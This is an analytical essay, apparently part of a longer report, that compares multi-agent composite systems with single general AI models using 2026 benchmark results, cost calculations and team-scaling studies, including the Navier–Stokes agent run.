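The last rule prevents the common error of averaging only the finished cases. Suppose general models matched one composite after 10 days and another after 60, but have not matched a third after 300 days. The two finished cases average 35 days, which makes absorption look faster than it is. The median of all three is 60 days, no matter when, or whether, general models match the third.

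The choice of score also matters. An examiner who looks only at records that composites set will always find that a composite came first, so the examiner should also check which kind of system first reached each higher score. For example, a general model that jumps from 50% to 85% may be the first system of any kind to pass 75%.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and gets two tries at applying it to a new grid.

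In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Johan Land, an independent researcher, describes a system he built for these puzzles that combines OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Together the models make up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. In some attempts the model receives the grids as text, in some it receives them as a picture, and in others it writes a program that transforms the grid. If the early attempts agree, the system stops. Otherwise, three more instances of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and picks two answers, and a points system combines the judges' choices.

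On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for Land's system, the highest on its leaderboard. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 54.2%. On 12 February, Google released an upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode (9to5Google, 2026; Google, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The upgrade had a verified score of 84.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February, the date of a review by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, 2026). *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that it scored 77.1% at $0.96 per puzzle. Land's system had cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 40 times as much.

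| System | Models | Public on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's system | Three, in up to 32 instances | 3 February | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgraded) | One, with parallel reasoning | 12 February | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One | 19 February | 77.1% |

The lag between the two announcements was therefore nine days. But Land had submitted his system on 15 December and waited seven weeks for an official result. Measured from his submission, the lag was 59 days. Google may also have had its upgrade working before releasing it, so the actual lag is uncertain, but it was at most about two months.

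*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) noted that single models had also overtaken agents in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro and the first Gemini 3 Deep Think scored far higher on this test than the leading agents, built by Pang and Berman. Land's system, using models that were new at the time, regained the lead for agents within months but lost it to newer models. Land expected this, writing that the same design should score higher with stronger models but that its advantage over the best single model would probably shrink.

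His records also show that the system got 128 of 167 test grids right on a public set of puzzles. In 127 of those cases, at least one attempt was already correct and the judges recognized it. Choosing the most common answer instead would have solved seven fewer grids. In the remaining case, every attempt was wrong, and a judge put together a correct answer from parts of several. Only that case clearly meets Tomašev and colleagues' criterion that a group solve something no member can.

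The system is also closer to a swarm than to a network of specialists. GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts and did all the judging. Of the 130 grids on which every attempt ran, 15 were solved in only one format (two as text, six as pictures and seven as code), but one model can work in all three. Land reports that Opus solved several puzzles that no other model did. But when he mixed models among the judges, the results were worse than with three copies of GPT-5.2.

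Some of Land's findings fit the bitter lesson. Detailed prompting templates and repeated refinement lowered the score because they made the attempts more alike. He also spent several months on a system for one family of puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led six of the ten tests in Artificial Analysis' general index on the day of the review. To become general first, composites would have to lead on most kinds of task at once, which would take many projects like his or one design that works almost everywhere.

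### Parallel attempts inside one product

Supporters of networks can reply that Deep Think is a group too. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits the December version's results to exploring several hypotheses in parallel, which sounds much like Land's 29 attempts. Google doesn't explain there whether the hypotheses come from separate instances, or how the mode chooses among them. The preview cost $77.16 per puzzle on ARC Prize's leaderboard, twice as much as Land's system, so it clearly used a lot of computing.

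If Deep Think does run separate instances, then in February a swarm of instances from one company overtook a mixture of models from three. That would be evidence against the claim that specialized agents will reach general AI first, but it would leave open whether groups of agents will.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better test, since neither review of it describes a parallel mode. On Artificial Analysis' index, it used only about 2% more tokens than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The company Poetiq had raised that to 54.0% with a harness that refined the model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 23 points higher than that without Poetiq's harness. Most of that improvement must have come from training.

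### FrontierMath Tier 4

Google's AI co-mathematician, a composite system, scored 48% in May 2026 on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 97.6% in September. These dates suggest that general models took at most three to four months to match the composite system, since Astra scored so far above 48% that an earlier general model may have reached that score first.

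The two scores come from different problem sets. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the co-mathematician's correct answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the old answer key. If 42% of Tier 4 problems had such errors and the co-mathematician had solved all of them, its true score would have been about 90%. That assumption is extreme, and Astra would still be ahead, but much of the apparent 50-point gap could come from the correction. A proper measurement would require running the co-mathematician on the corrected problems.

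### A lead that is still open in law

The clearest current example of a specialized version of a model staying ahead of the general one is in legal work. In the Harvey LAB-AA test, a model gets a detailed brief, finds the relevant facts in several documents and produces a piece of legal work. Work with an invented citation or another serious factual error scores zero. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November 2026 and claims it passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra for Law, a version OpenAI configured for lawyers, scored higher still.

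Specialization still helps in law, even when added to one of the strongest general models. But Astra for Law is a version of the same company's general model, so it is a weak example of a network beating a generalist. The lead is also new, and the next general model may erase it. A composite that had stayed ahead of every general model for a year would be much better evidence, but there is no such composite on ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath.

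### Functions that stay outside any model

Better training can't absorb everything. Four functions remain outside a model however capable it becomes.

| Function | What stays outside | What a general model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | A hospital's patient records | Read them during a task, if the hospital allows it |
| Permissions | An airline's right to issue a ticket | Choose the flight and send the request |
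| Physical action | The arm that lifts a box | Decide how the arm should move |
| Exact computation | The program that adds up a million rows | Write the program and check the total |

These functions support a generalist with tools at least as much as they support a network of specialists. A database, a payment system and a calculator don't need any intelligence of their own. General models already do much of the thinking for physical work too. In Artificial Analysis' test with robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a test in which models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

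When ARC Prize verified Land's system, a privacy setting at OpenAI prevented GPT-5.2 from running its programs and correcting them. Land thinks this partly explains why the system scored about three points lower than in his own run on the public puzzles. A single model would get the same benefit from a code interpreter.

Private data is the best argument for specialized agents. A turbine manufacturer might have 20 years of repair records, too many for a model to read during a task, and train its own model on them to predict faults. If the company won't share the records, a network that includes its agent can do something valuable that no general model can match. But this may not make the network more general, because most educated adults can't predict turbine faults, and the tasks people routinely do seldom depend on private records.

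Permissions matter even less for generality, since a person without a bank's password isn't less intelligent than a clerk who has it. But permissions greatly affect what AI can do in the world, and a network of agents with many owners will have permissions that no single company's agent has.

### Whether specialists stay cheaper

General models have become cheaper very quickly, which tests the expectation of Tomašev and colleagues that specialists will stay slightly cheaper. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task on Artificial Analysis' index. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller general model. *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Sol matched Astra's score at $1.01 per task. The price of the same performance fell by about five-sixths in under eleven weeks.

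A specialist also has a fixed cost, because someone has to collect data, train or configure it, test it and keep it up to date. If the fixed cost is F, and each task costs g with the general model and c with the specialist, the specialist pays for itself after F / (g − c) tasks. The table assumes a hypothetical specialist that costs $50,000 to build.

| | General model | Specialist | Tasks needed to recover $50,000 |
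|---|---|---|---|
| September price | $6.24 | $0.50 | 8,700 |
| November price, specialist unchanged | $1.01 | $0.50 | 98,000 |
| November price, specialist falls in proportion | $1.01 | $0.08 | 54,000 |

A firm with 30,000 such tasks a year would have recovered its money in under four months at September's prices. In November it would need about two years, or more than three if the specialist's price didn't fall. A firm with a million tasks a year should still build the specialist. Cheaper general models therefore push specialists towards work that firms do in very large volumes, unless specialists also become cheaper to build, which is quite possible if agents build them.

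Businesses that want a cheaper alternative to a frontier model can often choose a smaller general model. OpenAI says Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the FrontierCode 2.0 coding test, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Sol is a general model, not a specialized one, but it meets the demand for "good enough" models that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

Systems that extend what AI can do have often cost more than single models. Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72. ToolOrchestra is an exception, because its small orchestrator helped a group beat GPT-5 by two points for less money. If more systems were both cheaper and more capable than the best general model, the economic argument would also support the claim that networks will get there first.

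### Which models lead now

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and practical work. It has 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Sol and the older GPT-6 Astra both score 57. A day after that ranking, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis found slightly better than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task.

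The ranking compares models, so it can't show whether the leaders would beat composite systems on the same tests. General models passed Land's score on ARC-AGI-2 in February, but Land's system used models from 2025. A fair comparison would test a November model against a composite that uses November's models. On FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra is so close to 100% that a composite has almost no room to do better. General models lead on all three benchmarks, but harder tests, particularly long jobs that draw on several fields, would better show whether a group adds anything.

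It is also getting harder to tell which leaderboard entries are single models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the leaderboard excluded nine of 122 tasks from Claude Fable 5.2's score because a fallback model had handled them. A customer who buys access to the top-ranked model may therefore sometimes get work from two models.

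## Measuring how much of a result the group produced

When a group of agents solves a hard problem, the model, the cooperation, the amount of computing and the people running the experiment all contribute. The finished proof or program doesn't show which of these mattered most. To measure how much one contributed, an experimenter has to change it and hold the rest fixed.

### Four comparisons

Suppose ten agents working together for a day score 70 on a task, and one agent working for a day scores 50. The group used ten times as much computing, so cooperation may account for little of the 20-point gain. To check, the experimenter can use the same amount of computing without cooperation, either by running ten agents separately and keeping the best result or by letting one agent work for ten days. If the separate agents reach 62 and the long-running agent reaches 64, extra computing explains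 14 of the points and cooperation explains the other 6.

| Comparison | A win for the group shows that | It can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Equal total budget (the same money, tokens or agent-hours) | Cooperation makes better use of computing | Whether a single agent would catch up with a larger budget |
| Equal elapsed time | The group does better under a deadline | Whether the group won only by using more computing |
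| Copies against a mixed team, at equal cost | Differences between the models help | Whether one better model would help more |
| Removing one member at a time | The group depends on that member | How to divide credit between members who need each other |

Removing members is the easiest of these methods to misread. Suppose a coder and a writer each score 20 alone and 80 together. Removing either lowers the score by 60 points, so the two losses add up to 120, more than the pair scored. Now suppose two generalists each score 80 alone and 80 together. Removing either leaves the score at 80, which seems to give neither any credit.

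Game theorists have a fairer method, the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. It gives each member 40 points in both pairs. That divides the credit sensibly, but it doesn't distinguish agents that need each other from agents that duplicate each other. It also requires testing every possible subgroup. Ten agents have 1,023 subgroups, and a swarm of thousands has far too many to test.

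An equal-budget comparison is more practical. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. An automatic search improved the prompts on both sides, and both got the same total number of model calls. The single agent's success rate rose by 9.7 percentage points and the team's by 11.2, a difference of two tasks out of 134 that could easily be luck. When the team got two to three times as many calls as the single agent, both succeeded on 73.9% of the tasks, so neither the roles nor the extra computing produced a measurable gain in this test.

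### The Navier–Stokes run

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. OpenAI's researchers had started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that other people had solved two of the prize problems. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, they had a proposed proof after about 88 hours, and the successful group ran roughly 10,000 agents at once. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

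Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI says the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

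The 10,000 agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours. One agent writing at the same pace would need 100 years to use the same budget, so an equal-budget test against a single agent is impossible in practice. OpenAI could have tested smaller groups but didn't. Noam Brown said on a podcast that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents. A group of 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried it because running thousands of agents costs so much.

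Brown gave most of the credit to the model. Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He works on multi-agent systems, so he had little reason to play down their part, though crediting the model suits his employer, which sells models. His figure is a judgement, and its meaning depends on what he was comparing the group with. If one instance would have found the proof after several years, the group's contribution was almost entirely to find it in September instead.

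The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they spent most of their effort on their own work. That fits Brown's view but doesn't prove it, since one message with a good idea can redirect a thousand agents.

OpenAI's researchers also contributed by moving resources between groups and consolidating intermediate insights throughout the run. They also decided when to try the problem, after hearing that similar problems were being solved. If people were allowed only to set the task and judge the result, an examiner would have to repeat the run without this help before giving the agents full credit.

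Outsiders have checked the mathematics more thoroughly than the account of how the agents produced it. OpenAI published a paper and the Lean code, so anyone can examine them (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*). The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct, according to Quanta Magazine. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI is the only source for the number of agents, their messages and the researchers' part in the work.

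OpenAI's next batch of results gives Brown's view some support. In October the company released 722 math manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. So a strong model can do a lot of new mathematics alone. The comparison is loose, however, because the problems varied in difficulty, and those a single agent solved may have been much easier than Navier–Stokes.

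### Better results or the same results sooner

Anthropic has run the kind of scaling test that OpenAI skipped. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model, compares groups of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came between one agent and ten, and the gains after that were much smaller. After two hours, the group of 100 was far ahead of the groups of 10 and 30, but they caught up with more time.

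Going from 10 agents to 100 therefore mostly saved time. The step from one agent to ten is harder to interpret, because ten agents use roughly ten times as much computing in the same number of hours. Running one agent ten separate times and keeping the best result might have achieved much of that gain.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) used a test based on Anthropic's to evaluate a model trained on collective rewards, which credit agents for what their group achieves. A single agent and an organisation of up to eight hired agents under a "CEO" agent each got 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a question. Then the hired agents left, and the CEO wrote the report without a time limit. The organisation did worse than the single agent at 3 minutes, when planning took up too much of the time, and better at the longer limits. Giving both the same amount of time favours the organisation, because it could have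 eight agents searching at once.

Two tests in *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) show that a team's lead over a single agent can depend on whether they are compared at equal spending or equal time. In the first, a team and a single agent, both using Opus 5.5, tried to speed up part of a language model on an AMD chip. After each had spent $300, the team had made it 2.13 times as fast and the single agent 1.65 times. In the second, they tried to improve software that runs a mixture-of-experts model on a Mac. After each had spent $200, the team had gained 5.6% and the single agent 4.7%. The single agent took the full 20 hours to spend that much, while the team spent $509 in the same time and gained 8.3%.

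In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single agent on ProgramBench, a programming test, but they cost more and took longer. Teams in one of the two arrangements took about 3.5 times as long. A fair test would have given the single agent the same time and money, which it could have used to check its program or start again.

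### Ord's estimate of λ

Economists use the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ (lambda), to measure how much adding workers speeds up a job. In its simplest form, N workers finish a job N^λ times as fast as one. A hundred workers are therefore a hundred times as fast as one if λ is 1, and no faster than one if λ is 0.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol is between 0.5 and 0.7, which he says is close to economists' estimates for human teams. If λ is 0.5, a hundred agents would finish 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast as one and do 100 / 10 = 10 times as much total work. If λ is 0.7, they would finish 100^0.7 ≈ 25 times as fast and do about 100 / 25 = 4 times as much.

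| Agents | Times faster (λ = 0.5) | Total work (λ = 0.5) | Times faster (λ = 0.7) | Total work (λ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2× | 5 | 2× |
| 100 | 10 | 10× | 25 | 4× |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32× | 126 | 8× |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100× | 631 | 16× |

An experimenter can estimate λ from two group sizes. If 10 agents need four hours to reach a certain score and 100 agents need one hour, a tenfold increase in agents made the work four times faster, so λ = ln 4 / ln 10 ≈ 0.6.

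The formula gives rough estimates for smaller runs on Navier–Stokes. A single agent would have needed 100 to 631 times as long as 88 hours, or between one and six years. A group of 1,000 would have needed 12 to 18 days and cost a third to a half as much as the actual run. These figures extrapolate far from Ord's estimate, which he made for a different model. λ also probably falls as groups grow, since Anthropic's gains shrank sharply after ten agents.

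The formula also works only if a single agent would eventually solve the problem. Otherwise, there is no solo time to divide by, and λ can't measure what the group added.

### A game that only a team finished

Park, Kontonis and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research found a case of this kind in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (17 September 2026). They put identical agents in a shared workspace with no assigned roles or orchestrator. The agents recorded their findings, failures and scores in a common log. They were supposed to start with different approaches and adopt another agent's only when it was clearly better.

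The first experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, with 64 solo trials and 20 trials of each team size on every game. Teams of five finished 8.0% of the games, while the best of five independent agents finished 2.2%. Matching the teams of five would have taken 33 independent agents. Teams of three finished 4.6%, which would have taken 13 independent agents to match.

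The clearest result concerned one game, LP85. None of the 64 solo agents finished it, but teams of five did so in 65% of their trials. A solo agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%. At that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed about 21% of the time, which is far below 65%, so luck can't explain the difference.

Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, matching the team's total, to test whether it only needed more room to explore. On LP85, it cleared no level in more than 10% of its trials. In SB26, the other game they tested this way, it never finished, while the team finished in 15% of its trials and the best of five independent agents finished in about 8%. The difference between the team and the best of five could easily be chance, since the team had only 20 trials. The researchers had also chosen both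 games because communication helped there, so the results can't show how often a team beats a single agent with the same total number of moves.

The independent agents did better than the teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When the researchers split one agent's moves among the five members of a team, the team did worse than one agent with the same total number of moves. By the end of the main experiment, the teams had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, so comparing five agents with five did not hold tokens equal. But the independent agents would have needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to match their results.

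Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. Suppose a job has two stages. Agent A would need 1 hour for the first stage and 5 for the second, and agent B would need 4 and 2. Working separately, both finish after 6 hours. If they share results, A finishes the first stage after 1 hour, B takes over from there, and the job is done after 3. For m stages and k agents, the two completion times are

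T(separate) = the smallest, over the agents, of (stage 1 + … + stage m)

T(team) = (smallest time for stage 1) + … + (smallest time for stage m)

In the model, a team never takes longer than a single agent working alone. With more stages, one agent is less likely to be quick at all of them, so the team's advantage grows. The model ignores the time that communication takes and assumes that every agent can tell when a stage is complete. If the agents all copy the same approach, they no longer search independently, and much of the benefit disappears.

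The researchers found a relay like this in their second experiment, in which agents wrote programs to pack irregular pieces into a small rectangle. Agent a1 suggested placing each piece where it touches the most pieces already in the rectangle, but its own version was slow and barely raised the score. Agent a2 rebuilt the method from a1's message alone and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. Agent a3 then counted contact with the rectangle's sides as well. The team reached 0.945 on a scale where 1 means no wasted space. The best of 60 solo agents reached 0.883, with the same total agent-hours as the 20 teams of three.

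In the third experiment, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to make the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Together they got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution the researchers knew of.

All three tasks let agents measure their progress as they go, but Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, often gives incomplete feedback until the end. Teams of two Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 60.7% of its tasks, compared with 52.5% for one agent and 62.4% for the better of two independent attempts. Letting the agents communicate therefore gave no gain over simply making a second attempt. Park and colleagues ran only two team trials on this benchmark and tested one harness throughout, so they don't claim to have found the exact conditions for success.

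The LP85 finding also dates quickly. It shows that a team of Sonnet 4.6 agents can do something that one Sonnet 4.6 agent cannot, but Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on this benchmark. Within months, a better single model can therefore gain the same ability as a team of weaker agents.

### Many small teams or one large one

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the group that built the EMO model) compared 100 agents working separately, in ten teams of ten, and as one team of 100. Members of a team shared a forum. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked on 12 long tasks such as speeding up graphics-chip code, formalizing mathematics and finding software exploits. Every agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored each submission.

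Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where the researchers tried a single team of 100, the ten teams beat it by 8% to 30%. The single team's score fell on all four as it grew from 64 to 100 agents. The researchers think that agents in a large group copy one another until they all pursue the same solution.

Wang and colleagues explain why small teams win with a formula for the best of several attempts. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n attempts is

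best of n ≈ μ + σ × a(n)

where a(n) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On one task, sorting the nodes of a network into classes, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

The teams get fewer attempts, but their attempts score much higher on average. The formula predicts a 13% advantage for teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. One team of 100 gets a single attempt, so it gains nothing from keeping the best. The formula works less well when many attempts fail completely or reach the maximum score, and it predicted the wrong winner on 3 of the 12 tasks.

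On three tasks, the researchers replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned all the work and collected the results, and the workers did not communicate with each other. These teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents at every budget, because the workers had to wait for the orchestrator. A better orchestrator might do better, but this result weakens the assumption that a network needs one at its centre.

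The result most relevant to the patchwork hypothesis compares teams of cheap agents with separate agents running a more expensive model. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. With the budget for five separate Sol agents, Qwen teams scored higher on four of eight tasks. On one task, formalizing a hard piece of mathematics, a single Sol agent beat a single Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 points and five Sol agents scored 47.9. So at equal cost, a group of weaker agents sometimes outperforms a much stronger model. But the Sol agents worked alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether a small team of them would have won at the same price. Sol was also no longer OpenAI's best model when the paper appeared.

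The evidence on very large teams is limited. The researchers ran teams larger than ten only one to five times at each size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum index listed only unread posts and the newest ones, so a better forum might have improved the results. The results still give reason to doubt that 10,000 agents in one group was the best use of OpenAI's money. With a good automatic checker, 100 groups of 100 might have had a better chance.

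### When speed becomes capability

In practice, a group adds ability rather than just speed when a single agent levels off below the group's result, because more time wouldn't help the agent catch up. On Wang and colleagues' network task, a single agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that worked for 6 hours and shared what they learned used the same 12 agent-hours, but raised the average by 5.4 points. In Park and colleagues' packing task, the best solo agents levelled off at 0.893 even with up to 72 hours, while a team reached 0.922.

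If the solo curve is still rising, the group has only saved time, though time can matter as much as ability. A forecast of tomorrow's flood is useless next week, and a defender who needs a month to close a security hole can't stop an attacker who needs a day to exploit it. A single agent that would have needed six years to prove the Navier–Stokes result is hardly an alternative, because nobody would keep a 2026 model running until 2032 when much better models would come out well before then.

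AI research is the most important case. A swarm that runs experiments on how to train better models makes the next model smarter without getting smarter itself. Understanding AI reports that Brown doubts swarms will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. Ord estimates that working three times as fast takes about 5 to 9 times as many agents, and working a hundred times as fast takes between about 700 and 10,000 times as many. With that many agents, real research would speed up less, since experiments also need computers and take time to run. λ might also be higher for research than for most work, because researchers can check their progress as they go, as the agents in Park and colleagues' successful tasks could.

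Faster research by a swarm of agents could make the patchwork hypothesis less likely to hold. If copies of today's models help a laboratory build a better model sooner, the first generally capable system might be that single model. The group would have helped produce it but would not itself have been general.

### Models trained to work together

Credit becomes harder to assign when a lab trains a model to cooperate. In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed with Brown that learned cooperation would replace hand-written roles, and expected labs to spend part of their growing computing budgets on training models to cooperate. OpenAI's multi-agent training and the collective rewards of *Avalon-M1* are early examples.

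Ho and Denain also warned against crediting cooperation for gains that come from using more tokens. Anthropic's research feature, in which one instance of Claude coordinates several others, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90% on Anthropic's own test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Ho and Denain pointed out that a single agent might be unable to use that many tokens well because its context window would fill up. In that case, the group's advantage comes partly from having several fresh context windows, and a harness that clears and summarizes one agent's context might capture some of the same benefit.

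Suppose a model scores 50 alone and 52 in a team. The laboratory then trains it to cooperate, and it scores 55 alone and 70 in a team. The group added 2 points before training and 15 after, so most of those 15 points depend on both the group and a skill that training stored in the model's parameters. An experimenter who tests only the finished model will credit all 15 to the group. Finding the mistake takes four tests (each version of the model, alone and in a team), and usually only the laboratory has both versions.

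The solo baseline can mislead as well. Messages distracted the earlier reasoning models, which had learned to think alone. A model trained mostly in groups could have the opposite weakness and do worse alone than it would have with different training. Comparing the group's score with that model's solo score would then give the group too much credit.

### Mixed teams

In each of these large experiments (the Navier–Stokes agents, Anthropic's groups of up to 100, and the teams that Park and Wang tested), the agents were copies of one general model, so they differed only in what they had tried and read. The results are good evidence that cooperation can add ability, but they provide little evidence about specialists, which are supposed to add something that no copy of the generalist has.

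In theory, different models could add more, as the coders and writers did in the economic model by Imas and colleagues, who call the effect "mosaic intelligence". But Park and colleagues cite earlier work by Pappu and others in which mixed teams did worse than their best member, even when the researchers told the team which member was best. The weaker agents' opinions diluted the expert's.

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) came closest that year to an equal-budget test of mixed teams. It paired one model that plans with another that carries out the plan, and compared these pairs with teams in which one model did both jobs. The table gives the best mixed pair on each benchmark and its price per task.

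| Benchmark | Planner and executor | Mixed pair | Same model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using tools) | GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4%, $0.042 | GLM-5.1: 72.4%, about twice the cost |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 | 93.3%, $0.011 | Claude Opus 4.6: 93.3%, about six times the cost |
| FinanceBench (company finances) | Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0%, $0.009 | Claude Opus 4.6: lower, 23 times the cost |
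| IMO-AnswerBench (competition mathematics) | Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6%, $0.108 | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.2%, $1.283 |
| SWEBench (fixing software) | GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 | 76.2%, $0.021 | Best same-model team: about 68%, higher cost |

Mixed pairs were at least as accurate as the same-model teams and much cheaper. On tool use and software, they were clearly more accurate, by eight points. This supports the economic argument for networks, since a buyer can use an expensive model to plan and a cheap one to do the rest.

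It is a much weaker test of specialists. The models are all general ones that differ in price and quality, and they split the job into planning and execution, not into fields such as law and chemistry. Both models in the FinanceBench pair come from the same family. The table also shows the best pair on each benchmark, and choosing the winner after seeing many scores tends to overstate how good it is. Finally, the comparison is with other teams, so a single strong agent with the same budget of a few cents might have done as well, as one did on ALFWorld.

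No published study from 2026 seems to have tested a team of models trained for different fields against the best single model on the same budget. Such a test would need tasks that combine fields, such as a patent dispute over a new drug. It would compare three setups with the same budget for each task: a team of specialists, a team of copies of the best general model, and one instance of that model working alone with good tools. The experimenter could then replace the chemistry specialist with a copy of the general model, instead of removing it. If the team's score barely changed, the specialist would have contributed about as much as the copy did.

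## Signs that would show which path AI is taking

Until someone tests a team of specialized agents against the best single model on the same budget, observers have to rely on less direct evidence, such as records of which models businesses use and maps of which agents contact one another. Much of that evidence would look the same whichever path AI took.

### What Tomašev and colleagues would look for

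A developer can run a standard set of tests on a single model. A network of many companies' agents, by contrast, "may lack a clear moment of arrival", as Tomašev and colleagues put it. They suggest watching for four things:

- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general intelligence.
- The hardest task that any coalition of agents can complete gets harder.
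- New collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability at a faster rate.
- Parts of the network settle into stable, busy sub-networks, which they call "intelligence cores".

They would be most concerned by a sudden jump in problem-solving that came with closer coordination and a build-up of resources. These are sensible signs that a group is becoming powerful, but all four could also appear if a single generalist came first.

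Copies of one frontier model can together solve tasks that a single copy cannot, so the first sign would appear in a laboratory about to release a general model. The third sign would appear whenever a better general model came out, because developers would connect it to other agents and tools and find new uses for the combinations.

The second sign is the ratio between the longest job the best coalition can finish and the longest job the best single model can finish, measured by how long each job would take a person. Suppose the best model can finish 4-hour jobs and the best coalition can finish 6-hour jobs. If a new model manages 12 hours a year later and a coalition of its copies manages 18, the coalition's limit has tripled but the ratio is still 1.5. If the best model had stayed at 4 hours and better coordination had produced the whole gain, the ratio would have risen to 4.5.

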